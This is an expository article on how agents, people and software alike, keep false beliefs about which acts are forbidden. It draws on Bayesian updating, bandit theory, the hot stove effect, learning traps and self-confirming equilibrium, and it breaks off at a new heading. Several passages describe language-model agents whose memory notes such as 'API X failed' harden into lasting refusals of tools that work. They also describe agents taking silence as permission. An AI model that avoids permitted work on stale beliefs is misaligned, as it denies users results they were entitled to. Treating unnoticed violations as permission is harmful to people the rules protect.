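# Self-confirming errors about what is forbidden

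## How an agent's behavior decides what it learns about the rules

People, firms, animals and computer programs often act under rules they only partly know. A new employee has not read the whole staff handbook, a driver abroad guesses at the parking regulations, and a program that carries out tasks on someone's computer may have to work out from error messages what it is allowed to access. Economists and computer scientists call anything that chooses among possible acts an agent. The boundary is the true division of an agent's possible acts into permitted and forbidden ones. Agents rarely know the whole boundary, and their beliefs about it come from instructions, from other agents and from what happened when they tried things.

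An agent sees the results only of the acts it performs, and it chooses those acts partly by what it already believes is forbidden, so its beliefs help determine what evidence it gets to correct them. If it wrongly believes an act is forbidden, it avoids the act and doesn't discover the mistake. An agent that wrongly believes an act is permitted will go ahead, and may take silence as approval if nobody objects. Either mistake can last indefinitely even if the agent reasons correctly. Game theorists, statisticians who study repeated choice, psychologists and, more recently, developers of AI agents have encountered versions of this problem, mostly under different names.

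### The loop

Suppose a cyclist has just moved to a town that allows cycling in its park. Riding to work through the park is ten minutes faster than taking the road around it. On the third morning, a stranger on the park path shouts at a dog as she passes. She thinks the shout is meant for her and concludes that the park is closed to bicycles.

A cyclist who believes that bicycles are forbidden in the park takes the road instead. A fine or a warden's reprimand would be a violation signal, meaning anything an agent observes that indicates an act was forbidden. She gets no such signal on the road, and she would get none there whether or not the park were open to bicycles. The ride therefore gives her no evidence about the park's rule, so her belief stays the same and she takes the road again the next morning. Repeating the trip teaches her nothing more about the rule, however many times she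 does it.

*Rationally Biased Learning* (De Lara, 2017) describes the same structure with a walker who sees the grass moving and must either cross it, at the risk of a snake, or make a long detour. A walker who crosses observes whether there was a snake. A walker who takes the detour observes nothing, and the model represents this with the same symbol whether or not there was a snake. Taking the detour therefore can't correct a mistaken belief that the grass hides a snake.

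Software can fall into this loop too. In a language-model agent, a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) picks an action such as running a command, reads the result and picks the next action. Many of these agents keep an agent memory, text that they write during one task and read in later ones. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the documentation of the open-source agent Hermes, describes a notes file of at most 2,200 characters where the agent records its tools' quirks and other information. The program loads this file at the start of every session.

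In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that sends requests to an outside service, API X, several of which time out. The service may only be limiting traffic temporarily, but the agent writes down "API X failed". In later sessions it reads the note and does not call the service, so it never sees the successful call that would contradict the note. A timeout is a fault rather than a ban, but some memory systems condense such an episode further into "avoid API X", which then works as a prohibition. An agent could similarly record a false rule after a "permission denied" message that came from an expired password.

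### False prohibition and false permission

The cyclist's mistake is a false prohibition, the belief that a permitted act is forbidden. The opposite mistake is a false permission, the belief that a forbidden act is permitted. The two differ in how an agent could learn to correct them.

A false belief that something is forbidden can prevent the experience that would correct it. If a cyclist wrongly thinks that cycling in the park is forbidden, only an uneventful ride through it could refute her belief, and the belief keeps her from taking that ride. She may have misunderstood a shout, taken a neighbor's bad advice, or remembered a ban that was real last year but has since lapsed. In each case, she stays on the road and learns nothing new about the rule.

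Now suppose the town has closed the park to bicycles, but the cyclist thinks it is open. Each of her daily rides through the park tests that belief, because a warden may stop her and correct it. But if the park has no wardens, she can break the rule for years without finding out.

People go back to restaurants they like, so they will probably soon find out if they have overrated one. They stop going to restaurants they dislike, so they miss the meals that might change their minds. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this well-known pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either. With rules, only the tendency to stay too cautious carries over reliably. A diner discovers a bad meal by eating it, but the penalty for a forbidden act usually depends on somebody noticing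 the act and responding to it. An agent that is too optimistic about what the rules allow may therefore not learn better by acting.

An error is self-confirming when it leads an agent to behave in ways whose results never contradict it. If an agent wrongly believes that an act is forbidden, the error becomes self-confirming as soon as the agent stops trying the act, unless it learns the truth from another source, such as a signpost or a colleague. A mistaken belief that an act is allowed becomes self-confirming only where the agent gets no signal that it has broken a rule.

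### How evidence moves a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how far a belief should move when evidence arrives. The agent starts with some probability that the act is forbidden. It then compares how likely its latest observation would be if the act were forbidden with how likely the same observation would be if the act were permitted. In terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{forbidden}\mid\text{observation})}{P(\text{permitted}\mid\text{observation})}=\frac{P(\text{forbidden})}{P(\text{permitted})}\times\frac{P(\text{observation}\mid\text{forbidden})}{P(\text{observation}\mid\text{permitted})}$$

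Only the last fraction can change the cyclist's belief. When she rides on the road, it equals one, because an uneventful ride around the park is equally likely under either rule. Changing her belief would therefore be a mistake, and her failure to learn is no sign of stubbornness.

When someone acts and nobody objects, the silence can be evidence that the act is allowed. Suppose a warden patrols a park one day in five and stops every cyclist if cycling is banned, while nobody stops cyclists if it is allowed. The probability of riding without being stopped is then 4/5 under a ban and 1 without one. After such a ride, a cyclist who began at even odds should move to odds of 4 to 5, which lowers her probability of a ban from 50% to about 44%. If there is a ban, she has moved further from the truth even though she responded correctly to what she saw.

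How much she learns from a ride on which nobody stops her depends on how often she thinks wardens patrol. One such ride settles whether riding is allowed if she thinks a warden is there every day, but she learns nothing from even a hundred if she thinks no warden ever comes. She can also be wrong about the patrols, and riding without being stopped may not correct that mistake.

Language-model agents seldom carry such probabilities from one task to the next. As Liao and colleagues point out, a note like "API X failed" records one conclusion but omits the rival explanations and how likely they were. An agent that reads the note later cannot tell whether the conclusion was nearly certain or a guess.

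### What feedback there can be

What an agent learns about the rules depends on two features of the feedback. The first is whether the agent must perform an act to get feedback on it. A published list of rules covers acts that nobody has tried, while a park warden reacts only to what visitors do. The second is how reliably a violation produces a signal. The table sorts the cases, assuming that nobody sends a signal by mistake and that the agent knows which case it is in.

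| Feedback | Effect on a false prohibition | Effect on a false permission |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on every act, performed or not | Corrects it without a trial | Corrects it without a violation |
| Signal only when the agent acts, on every violation | None while the agent abstains; one quiet trial would correct it | Corrects it at the first use |
| Signal only when the agent acts, on some violations | None while the agent abstains; a quiet trial is weak evidence | Corrects it sooner or later, after quiet uses that strengthen it |
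| No signal at all | None, and a trial would not help | None |

In practice, signals sometimes arrive by mistake, as with the shout in the park, and many false prohibitions begin this way. Agents also often do not know which row describes their situation. An agent in the bottom row that believes it is in the second will take its first unpunished violation as proof of permission.

Spot checks, in the third row, may be the most awkward case. They eventually catch a persistent violator, but until then an honest learner grows more confident, each time it performs the act, in its mistaken belief that the act is allowed. Spot checks also make a false prohibition hard to correct, because an agent that tries the act once and goes unpunished learns little when it may simply not have been checked.

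### Policies, paths and exploration

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its acts in each situation. De Lara defines it as a mapping from everything the agent has observed so far to its next act, so a policy can change as observations come in and will not change if they stop. The cyclist's policy is to take the road no matter what day it is.

Situations that an agent's current policy leads to are on path, and those it never leads to are off path. For the cyclist, the road is on path and an encounter with a park warden is off path. She would find out within a week if she were wrong about the traffic on the road, but nothing she encounters would correct even a wildly wrong belief about the warden. Game theorists use the term self-confirming equilibrium for a steady state in which everyone acts best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are right about everything that happens but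 may be wrong about what doesn't.

To correct a self-confirming error, the agent has to go off path on purpose or hear from someone who has been there. Exploration means choosing an act for what it will reveal and not only for its expected payoff. Levine's *Learning and Friends* distinguishes passive learning, which comes from observing the consequences of one's own acts, from active learning, which takes deliberate experiment. The cyclist does plenty of passive learning on her commute.

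Riding through the park once would be exploration. It might cost her a fine, or it might save her ten minutes every morning afterward. The trial looks attractive if she expects to commute for ten years, but not if she leaves town next week, even though her belief is equally false and equally easy to check in both cases. Whether exploration is worthwhile thus depends on how long the agent can use the answer and whether the feedback will provide one. Testing a rule also carries a risk that trying a new restaurant does not, because if the belief turns out to be true, the experiment was itself a violation.

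### Why this is not confirmation bias

The cyclist's case can sound like confirmation bias, which Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, describes as the "seeking or interpreting of evidence in ways that are partial to existing beliefs". A cyclist with confirmation bias might see a council notice that welcomes bicycles and misinterpret it, deciding that it must refer to some other park.

The cyclist in the loop doesn't mishandle any evidence, and she would believe the notice if she saw it. She avoids the park to avoid a fine, not to protect her opinion. The distinction is less clear for the "seeking" half of Nickerson's phrase, since an agent that avoids an act does end up with a one-sided sample. But that sample results from sensible caution, and it would be the same for an agent with no attachment to its beliefs.

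Being aware of the problem doesn't cure it either. Le Mens and Denrell (2011) prove in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling* that systematic errors of judgment can arise even in decision makers who process their information perfectly and know how their sample came about, provided their search is "interested", meaning that they care about the payoffs of what they sample and are not sampling only to learn. The cyclist may know that she has no recent evidence from the park. She may even put the chance of a ban at only one in three and still take the road, if the fine is large enough. Advice to keep an open mind can help against confirmation bias, but it doesn't help her, because her mind is already open.

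### What each error costs

When an agent wrongly believes an act is forbidden, the agent or the people it works for lose the benefit of that act. The cyclist loses ten minutes a day. A software agent that avoids a working tool gives its user a slower or poorer result, and the user may never learn that a better one was available. The agent has trouble noticing this loss because it looks like an ordinary consequence of obeying the rules. The developers of Hermes evidently consider it a practical problem. In a posted copy of the program's source code, a file headed *Background memory/skill review* instructs the agent not to save notes that a tool is broken, because they "harden into refusals the agent cites against itself for months" after someone has fixed the fault.

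When an agent wrongly believes that something is permitted, the harm often falls on others, such as the walkers in a park that is closed to bicycles for their sake. The harm grows each time the agent acts on the belief. If no signal reaches the agent, very likely nobody else has traced the harm to its source either.

An agent cannot simply play safe, then, because each way of erring has its price. How the prices trade off is a matter of arithmetic. De Lara takes over from the psychologists Haselton and Nettle a critical probability above which avoidance is the better choice. Write $g$ for what the act gains over the alternative when it is permitted, and $h$ for what it loses against the alternative when it is forbidden. Leaving aside anything the agent might learn from the act, it does better to abstain whenever

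$$P(\text{forbidden})>\frac{g}{g+h}.$$

If an agent would lose 99 times as much from a forbidden act as it would gain from a permitted one, it will avoid any act it thinks has more than a 1% chance of being forbidden. A faint suspicion is then enough to keep it away, and once it stays away, nothing it experiences will reduce the suspicion. Heavier penalties lower this threshold further, and where agents are unsure which acts are forbidden, the lower threshold applies to permitted acts too. A town that triples its fine for cycling in closed parks can expect fewer cyclists in those parks and in some of the open ones.

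## Why one false alarm can end the learning

Suppose an agent can repeat one act as often as it likes. Each use brings a gain of 1 if the act is permitted and a loss of 10 if it is forbidden, and abstaining brings neither. The agent sees only an alarm, not the gain or loss, perhaps because that falls on someone else or arrives much later. The alarm sounds on nine in ten uses if the act is forbidden and on one in ten if it is permitted. If the agent abstains, the alarm has nothing to react to.

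The agent knows all of these numbers but doesn't know whether the act is forbidden. It starts out assigning a 5% probability that it is. With a possible gain of 1 and a possible loss of 10, abstaining is better only if that probability exceeds 1/(1+10), or about 9%, so the agent goes ahead.

### From 5% to 32% in one step

If the alarm sounds on the first try, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a ban by 0.9/0.1, which is 9:

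$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{0.9}{0.1}=\frac{1}{19}\times 9=\frac{9}{19}$$

Odds of 9 to 19 are a probability of 9/28, or about 32%. That is well above 9%, so the agent stops. It then gets no more evidence on the question, either from alarms or from their absence, so its belief stays at 32% forever.

The agent still thinks there is a 68% chance that the act is permitted. It avoids the act only because the loss from a mistake would be ten times the possible gain. Even so, it behaves just like an agent that firmly and wrongly believes the act is forbidden.

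A quiet first try divides the odds by 9, and an alarm on the second try returns them to where they began. Each silence cancels one alarm, so the agent's belief depends only on the number of alarms minus the number of silences.

| Alarms minus silences | Belief that the act is forbidden | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06% | Acts |
| −1 | 0.6% | Acts |
| 0 | 5% | Acts |
| +1 | 32% | Stops for good |

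This difference is a random walk, a quantity that moves one step up or down by chance at each turn. The agent stops if the walk ever rises one step above its starting point. Suppose the act is in fact permitted, and write $q$ for the probability that this happens. The alarm sounds on the first try with probability 0.1, and the agent stops at once. Otherwise the walk drops a step and must later climb two, and each of those climbs again has probability $q$. Hence

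$$q=0.1+0.9\,q^2,$$

which has the solutions 1 and 1/9. When the act is permitted, silences outnumber alarms in the long run and the walk tends downward, so it has a real chance of never climbing back, and the answer is 1/9. One agent in nine gives up a permitted act forever.

If the act is forbidden, the two probabilities swap and the equation becomes $q=0.9+0.1\,q^2$, whose solutions are 1 and 9. A probability can't exceed 1, so $q=1$ and every agent facing a forbidden act eventually stops, after 1.25 tries on average.

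In total, 11.1% of agents wrongly stop, and nearly all of them (10% of all agents) do so on the first try. If an agent's first few tries set off no alarm, it becomes confident enough that a later false alarm rarely stops it.

### Well-calibrated agents that are mostly wrong

Suppose a thousand agents each have their own act, and the 5% starting belief is accurate, so 50 of the acts are forbidden and 950 are permitted. All 50 agents with forbidden acts stop, and so do about 106 of the others. About 68% of the roughly 156 agents that have stopped are therefore avoiding a permitted act.

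Each agent puts the chance that its act is permitted at 68%, which is exactly right for the group. None of them has reasoned badly, and further reflection would not tell an agent whether its own act is one of the permitted ones.

The lasting errors are also all on the side of caution, where an agent avoids an act that is allowed. No agent keeps using a forbidden act forever, because using it keeps setting off the alarm. An observer who saw only the final behavior might attribute the errors to timidity.

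A more accurate alarm leaves fewer agents stuck, but some still get stuck. If the alarm were right 99% of the time in both cases, about one agent in 99 would wrongly stop. If it is right only 60% of the time, a single alarm no longer lifts the belief above 9%, and the agent stops only when alarms outnumber silences by two. But false alarms are so common that 4 in 9 agents with permitted acts still stop.

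### Patient agents can stop too

The agent in this example looks only one use ahead. At a belief of 32%, one more use would lose it about 2.5 on average, so it declines. A more farsighted agent might accept that loss, since a silence would bring its belief back down to 5%, and it could then gain from many more uses.

Economists describe patience with a discount factor $\rho$, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of a payoff for each period it has to wait. De Lara notes that the factor can also represent an uncertain lifespan, with $\rho=0.95$ corresponding to a mean lifetime of 19 periods. In the alarm example, an agent with this discount factor should keep acting when its belief that the act is banned is 32%. After a second net alarm, that belief reaches 81%. A permitted act could bring the agent at most $1/(1-0.95)=20$ in total, so a 19% chance that the act is permitted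 is worth at most 3.8. The next try alone has an expected loss of 8.1 from the possible ban, so the agent stops. If the act is in fact permitted, the agent makes this mistake with probability $(1/9)^2$, or one in 81.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent does not quit until the third net alarm, and the chance of error falls to one in 729. But any agent with a discount factor below 1, however patient, should quit at some number of net alarms, and an unlucky agent can reach that number even when the act is permitted. A more patient agent also commits more violations when the act really is forbidden, an average of 1.25 more for each extra net alarm it tolerates.

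Rothschild (1974) showed the general version of this result in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*. In a two-armed bandit problem, named after a slot machine with two levers, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options (the "arms") and sees the payoff only of the one it picks. With positive probability, an agent that discounts the future and makes the best possible use of its information will abandon the better arm after finitely many tries. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, credit Rothschild with naming this "incomplete learning".

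Later work showed that this was not specific to one model. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, showed that under general conditions an agent's beliefs settle, but not necessarily on the truth. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, gave a simple proof of incomplete learning for bandits with discounting and any number of arms. Without discounting, the corresponding optimal rule does lead to complete learning, according to a 1981 result by Kelly cited in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey of the field. An agent that values the distant future as much as the present can justify almost any short-term loss to learn the truth, but real agents have deadlines, budgets and finite lives.

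De Lara's walker doesn't know how often the grass hides a snake. Under the optimal policy, the walker compares the sure payoff of the detour with the Gittins index of crossing, a number that combines the expected payoff from crossing with the value of what crossing may teach. De Lara proves that a walker who follows this policy switches at most once, from crossing to avoiding, and only just after a snake has appeared, because an uneventful crossing never lowers the index. De Lara also proves that if the true danger is small enough that an informed walker would keep crossing, a walker who stops has overestimated it.

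The overestimation follows from the value of learning. The index is at least as high as the expected payoff of crossing, because the walker can ignore any information that isn't useful. By the time the index has dropped to the payoff of the detour, the walker's estimate of the danger must have reached the level at which the detour is the better choice, and the true danger is below that level. The walker's last observation is always a bad one, and no later observations offset it.

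### When a learner never experiments

Many practical systems are simpler than these optimal learners. They estimate the reward from each option and pick the highest, without ever trying an option just to learn about it. Computer scientists call this a greedy algorithm. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when it fails. Their answer uses the concept of a decoy, which is an alternative account of the world. The option that would be best under the decoy is inferior in reality, and it gives the same reward under both accounts.

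When an act is permitted, the false belief that it is forbidden is a decoy. Abstaining is the best choice under that belief but not in reality, and it gives no reward in either case. A greedy learner that comes to hold the belief therefore abstains and gets exactly the reward it expects. Slivkins and colleagues prove that wherever a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with a single trial of each option has a positive probability of getting stuck on the decoy forever.

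The opposite error, believing that a forbidden act is permitted, doesn't confirm itself if the learner can observe its payoffs. The learner would perform the act expecting to gain 1 and would lose 10, so the account in which the act is permitted is not a decoy. When there are no decoys, a greedy learner's mistakes grow only with the logarithm of time, but Slivkins and colleagues show that practically any sensible algorithm would also succeed on such problems. Their guarantee of failure when there is a decoy allows the probability of getting stuck to be very small. In the alarm example it is 1/9, because the stakes are lopsided and one signal is enough to cross the threshold.

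Learning from others doesn't remove the difficulty if they are equally reluctant to experiment. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) considers agents who look only to their own immediate payoff, and defines a learning failure as all but a few of them choosing the worse option. Optimism makes failure less likely, but the probability of failure is still at least $e^{-O(\eta)}$, where $\eta$ measures how far the agents' estimates may depart from the plain averages. The probability therefore falls no faster than exponentially as $\eta$ grows. In an office where everyone has heard that one colleague set off an alarm, a newcomer can ask the whole staff and still get only that one observation.

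### The hot stove effect without complete avoidance

The hot stove effect is the same mechanism seen across many learners at once. It doesn't require complete avoidance. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that a bias appears whenever learners sample less after a bad first impression than after a good one.

In Denrell's basic case, a learner tries an option $k$ times, with payoffs drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the average so far exceeds some cutoff $c$, the learner takes $h$ more samples, and otherwise only $l$ more. The learner then averages everything. The expected value of that final average, $\bar{x}_2$, is

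$$E[\bar{x}_2]=-\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{2\pi}}\left(\frac{1}{k+l}-\frac{1}{k+h}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{k\,c^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

In one example with $\sigma=1$ and $c=0$, a learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. The true mean is zero, but the expected final average is −0.141. Denrell reports that 58.7% of the final averages are negative (an exact calculation gives 58.5%). If the learner stopped sampling after a negative start, the expected final average would be −0.235.

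A bad first impression keeps more weight than a good one because the learner takes fewer samples after it. A learner whose first two payoffs average +1 takes ten more samples, which lower the expected final average to 1/6 if the true average is 0. If the first two average −1, the learner takes only one more, which raises the expected average only to −2/3. Good and bad luck are equally common at first, so the learner's estimates end up too low on average. Enough further samples would remove this bias, but a learner who has stopped sampling will never get them.

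Bayesian learners, who take the size of the sample into account, escape this on average. Denrell proves that the mean belief across all such learners stays equal to the mean of their shared starting belief, whatever the sampling policy, because a rational learner can't predict which way the evidence will move its belief. The same holds in the alarm example, where 156 of the thousand agents end up at 32%, the rest end up near zero, and the average is still 5%.

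Estimates can be unbiased on average and still be negative more often than positive. With the same sample sizes and an equal chance that the true value is positive or negative, 53.4% of Denrell's Bayesian learners end up with a negative estimate. When the payoffs are noisier, with a variance of 5 instead of 1, the share is 57.7%. The pessimists are less confident and less extreme than the optimists, which balances the average. But confidence matters little when the only decision is whether to act. In the alarm example, by contrast, most learners end up rightly convinced that the act is permitted, and only a minority are pessimistic.

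Forgetting offers some protection. Denrell and March found that learners try more risky and novel options when they adapt more slowly, less precisely or with less reliable recall. In the alarm example, an agent that forgot its alarm would return to its 5% starting belief and try again. But they also note that such learners are more likely to persist with options that really are poor. When the act is forbidden, each time the alarm agent forgets, it loses another 12.5 on average before it stops again.

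### People in learning traps

The alarm agent's error required a misleading signal, but experiments show that people can form similar errors from accurate feedback if they draw too broad a rule from it. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, study "learning traps," false beliefs that survive extensive experience. Their participants saw cartoon bees one at a time and chose whether to approach or avoid each one. They gained points for approaching friendly bees and lost points for approaching dangerous ones. Whether a bee was dangerous depended on a combination of two features. For instance, bees with two legs and single wings were dangerous, and all others were friendly.

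Some participants learned whether a bee was harmless only if they approached it. Despite ample opportunity, fewer than 25% of them found the correct rule, which used two features. Most settled on a one-feature rule, such as avoiding all bees with two legs. Someone who avoids every two-legged bee never loses points, but never discovers that two-legged bees with double wings are harmless. If all four combinations of legs and wings are equally common, that person misses a third of the harmless bees. Most participants in a second group, who learned the outcome whether or not they approached, found the correct rule.

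Here the false prohibition extends a true one. The learner is right that some two-legged bees are dangerous but wrong about where the dangerous category ends. Later experience doesn't show the learner that boundary, because the rule leads them to avoid the bees on both sides of it.

Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, traced this kind of trap to selective attention, the habit of watching a few features and ignoring the rest. In an experiment with 75 people, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2024) found that those whose attention was more selective, especially early in the task, were more likely to fall into the trap. Rich and Gureckis also tried several interventions that they expected to help, but people still fell into it.

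*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports three studies with an approach-avoid task that contained a learning trap. Preschoolers and children in their early school years explored more than adults did and learned the true structure of the task better. The adults' choice to explore less could still be reasonable, since exploring in such a task can lose more than it gains. The results suggest that people fall into the trap largely because of how they weigh payoffs against information, and less because of any limit on what they can work out.

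Research on fear has a close parallel. Someone who has learned to expect an electric shock after a light normally loses the fear once the light has come on many times without a shock, which is called extinction. But if they have a button that cancels the shock and press it every time, the absence of a shock is no evidence that the danger has passed, because they would expect no shock either way. The fear can persist through any number of these trials, an effect psychologists call protection from extinction. The error is harder to notice here than with the cyclist's detour, because the person keeps seeing the light and seems to be gaining experience.

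### Language models making repeated choices

Psychologists have also given language models repeated-choice tasks like those they use with people. Two of these experiments are relevant to false alarms, though both tested models that their developers have since replaced several times.

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) tested Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on choices between pairs of imaginary slot machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing. Like the alarm agent, the model saw only the result of the machine it chose. From its choices over 50 runs, the researchers estimated that better-than-expected results moved its expectations 87% of the way toward the new payoff, while worse-than-expected results moved them only 10%. If the model expected 25 cents, a win would raise its expectation to about 47 cents, while a loss would lower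 it to 22.5.

A learner like that is slow to abandon an option after one bad result, which makes a lasting false prohibition less likely and a lasting false permission more likely. The asymmetry depended on how the information was presented, and it disappeared when the text said someone else was making the choices. When the model was also shown what the machine it hadn't chosen would have paid, it learned more from that machine's worse-than-expected results than from its better-than-expected ones. In both cases, it gave more weight to results that favored its own choice.

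*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash alongside 110 people. One of the tasks has the same payoffs as the alarm example. In each of 100 rounds, participants chose between a sure zero and a gamble that paid 1 nine times in ten and otherwise lost 10. The gamble loses 0.1 per round on average, but people chose it 71% of the time and the models 74% to 90%, depending on the model and how it received the history of earlier rounds.

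The models reacted strongly to a loss, but only briefly. They rarely chose the gamble in the round after a loss of 10, but had largely gone back to it by the following round. People reacted less sharply and drew on a longer stretch of experience. In this task, however, avoiding the gamble could not stop anyone from learning about it, because after every round participants also saw what the other option would have paid, so a model that chose the sure zero was still shown the gamble's next win.

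Without that information, these models' behavior would have depended on which of two simple rules they followed. When GPT-4o mini received a full summary of earlier rounds, its choices matched both rules 98% of the time. One rule is to pick whichever option paid best in the last round, and the other is to stay with an option after a gain and leave it otherwise. The two are almost impossible to tell apart in this task under full feedback, but they lead to very different behavior if the payoff of the option not chosen is hidden. An agent that compares the last payoff it saw from each option would remember −10 for the gamble and 0 for abstaining, and would never gamble again. An agent that leaves any option that fails to pay would return to the gamble after one round of abstaining, unless it had written the loss down as a lesson for later sessions.

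## Self-confirming equilibrium and the false beliefs that patient learners keep

The agent in the alarm example learned alone, from a device with fixed error rates. People learning about rules more often deal with other people, such as wardens, neighbors and witnesses, whose reactions depend on their own beliefs. Game theorists study the steady states of such situations, in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. Fudenberg and Levine (1993) analyzed one kind, the self-confirming equilibrium, in a paper of the same name.

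### Right about everything that happens

A strategy is a complete plan that gives a player's choice at every decision point of a game. Chance events count as the choices of an extra player called Nature. Write $\sigma$ for the strategies in use, $s_i$ for a strategy that some people in role $i$ follow, and $\mu_i$ for their beliefs about what everyone else would do, Nature included. In the version that Fudenberg and Levine (2009) give in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, $\sigma$ is a self-confirming equilibrium if, for each such $s_i$, there are beliefs $\mu_i$ that meet two conditions:

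- (a) $s_i$ is a best response to $\mu_i$, so that $u_i(s_i,\mu_i)\ge u_i(s',\mu_i)$ for every alternative strategy $s'$, where $u_i$ is the expected payoff.
- (b) $\mu_i$ is correct at every decision point that play reaches when player $i$ follows $s_i$ and the others follow $\sigma$.

A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, requires condition (b) to hold at every decision point, including those that play never reaches, so players know what would happen if they alone acted differently.

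Suppose the park is open and the warden would let a cyclist pass. Taking the road for fear of a fine is then a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because a cyclist who knew how the warden would react would ride through the park.

The definition ties beliefs to strategies rather than roles, so people in the same role can disagree. Half of a town's commuters might ride through the park, knowing that nobody minds, while the other half take the road, believing they would be fined for riding through the park. Both groups are right about everything that happens to them, and the split can last if people learn only from their own trips.

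Some false beliefs disappear once players think about each other's motives. In *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) also require players to expect others to act in their own interest, at least until they do something unexpected. A cyclist who knows that wardens hate the paperwork can work out that a fine is unlikely without ever meeting a warden. This doesn't help if she is unsure about the rule itself, because a rule has no motives to reason about. Dislike of uncertainty makes false beliefs harder to correct. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) argue in *Self-confirming equilibrium and model uncertainty* that it adds a kind of status quo bias, since a player knows the consequences of the usual act and can only guess at those of the others.

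Laboratory games suggest that untested beliefs are expensive. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a way to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who rejects an offer knowingly gives up money. A proposer who offers more than necessary also loses money, but could find this out only by offering less. Fudenberg and Levine report that proposers unknowingly lost three to five times as much as responders knowingly gave up.

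### The river and the lightning

Under the second law in the Code of Hammurabi, an accused man had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house. If he came out unhurt, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house. The law makes sense only if guilty people drown more often than innocent ones. In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) define a superstition as any objectively false belief, and ask how one like this could last among people who learn rationally. They also ask why the law relied on the river, when it would have been easier to teach children that lightning strikes criminals.

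In their river game, a suspect first decides whether to commit a crime. If there is no crime, everyone gets a payoff of 0. If there is one, an accuser either names the culprit or falsely accuses a third person, and the accused is thrown into the river. If the accused survives, the accuser is punished instead. Suppose the punishment lowers a player's payoff by 4, the crime raises the suspect's payoff by 1, and a false accusation raises the accuser's by 1. Suppose also that half of those thrown into the river drown, whether guilty or not.

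An accuser who names the culprit is punished half the time, for an average payoff of −2. An accuser who believes that innocent people never drown expects a lie to always be punished, for a payoff of 1 − 4 = −3. In fact, the innocent drown as often as the guilty, so the average payoff from a lie is 1 − 2 = −1.

| Choice | Payoff as believed | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect commits no crime | 0 | 0 |
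| Suspect commits a crime, accuser is truthful | −1 | −1 |
| Accuser tells the truth | −2 | −2 |
| Accuser lies | −3 | −1 |

A single mistaken belief about how often the innocent drown keeps accusers honest, and honest accusers make crime unprofitable. Accusers are wrong about the penalty for lying, not the rule, since false accusation really is forbidden here. But like belief in a false prohibition, the error lasts because only an accuser who lies can discover it. Truthful accusers see guilty people drown half the time, as they expect, and learn nothing about the innocent.

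The lightning game has no accuser. Lightning strikes people with the same probability whether or not they commit crimes, but everyone learns as a child that it always strikes criminals. If the true probability is 1%, honest people get −0.04 on average and criminals get 0.96, but people expect criminals to get −3. Here too, a society without crime is in a self-confirming equilibrium.

Impatient people who never experiment could keep either superstition. To see what patient people would keep, Fudenberg and Levine model a population in which young players constantly replace old ones and players meet random partners every period. The young start with beliefs that lean toward what they learned as children but rule nothing out, and they plan optimally over their whole lives. Fudenberg and Levine first let lives grow longer and longer, then let the discount factor approach 1. They call what remains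 in the limit a patiently stable state.

Patient people stop believing in the lightning. A patient young person commits a few crimes to test the belief, because the result will be useful in every later period. Lightning strikes no more often than before, so the young person keeps committing crimes from then on. For any fixed discount factor, a few unlucky people may stop experimenting too soon, as some alarm agents did, but their share goes to zero in the limit.

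Young suspects in the river game also experiment by committing crimes. Truthful accusers name them, half of them suffer the punishment, and they learn, correctly, that crime is not worth the risk. (Fudenberg and Levine suggest thinking of the players as families or gangs, since a suspect who drowns cannot learn from the punishment.) The suspects soon stop, so crimes are rare and an accuser seldom gets to act.

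Rare opportunities make an experiment less valuable. Suppose an accuser gives a 10% chance to the truth, that half of innocent people drown, and a 90% chance to the official teaching that none do. A lie then has an expected payoff of 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.8, which is 0.8 worse than telling the truth. With probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, the innocent person drowns and so refutes the teaching. After that, the accuser can gain 1 by lying at every later opportunity. If an opportunity arises with probability $r$ in each period and the discount factor is $\rho$, the experiment is worthwhile only if

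$$0.05\times\frac{r\rho}{1-\rho}>0.8.$$

With $\rho=0.95$, the left side is 0.95 for an accuser who can act in every period, so that accuser should try the lie. If the accuser could act only once in a hundred periods, the left side would be less than 0.01. That accuser tells the truth for life and never learns that the river is equally likely to drown the innocent and the guilty.

Fudenberg and Levine also consider a game without the river, in which an accusation alone is enough to convict and accusers face no risk. An accuser then knows that the payoff is 0 for telling the truth and 1 for lying. Accusers therefore lie, and people do better by committing crimes. The river supports honesty because it adds a step whose outcome the accuser has to guess.

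### One step off the path and two

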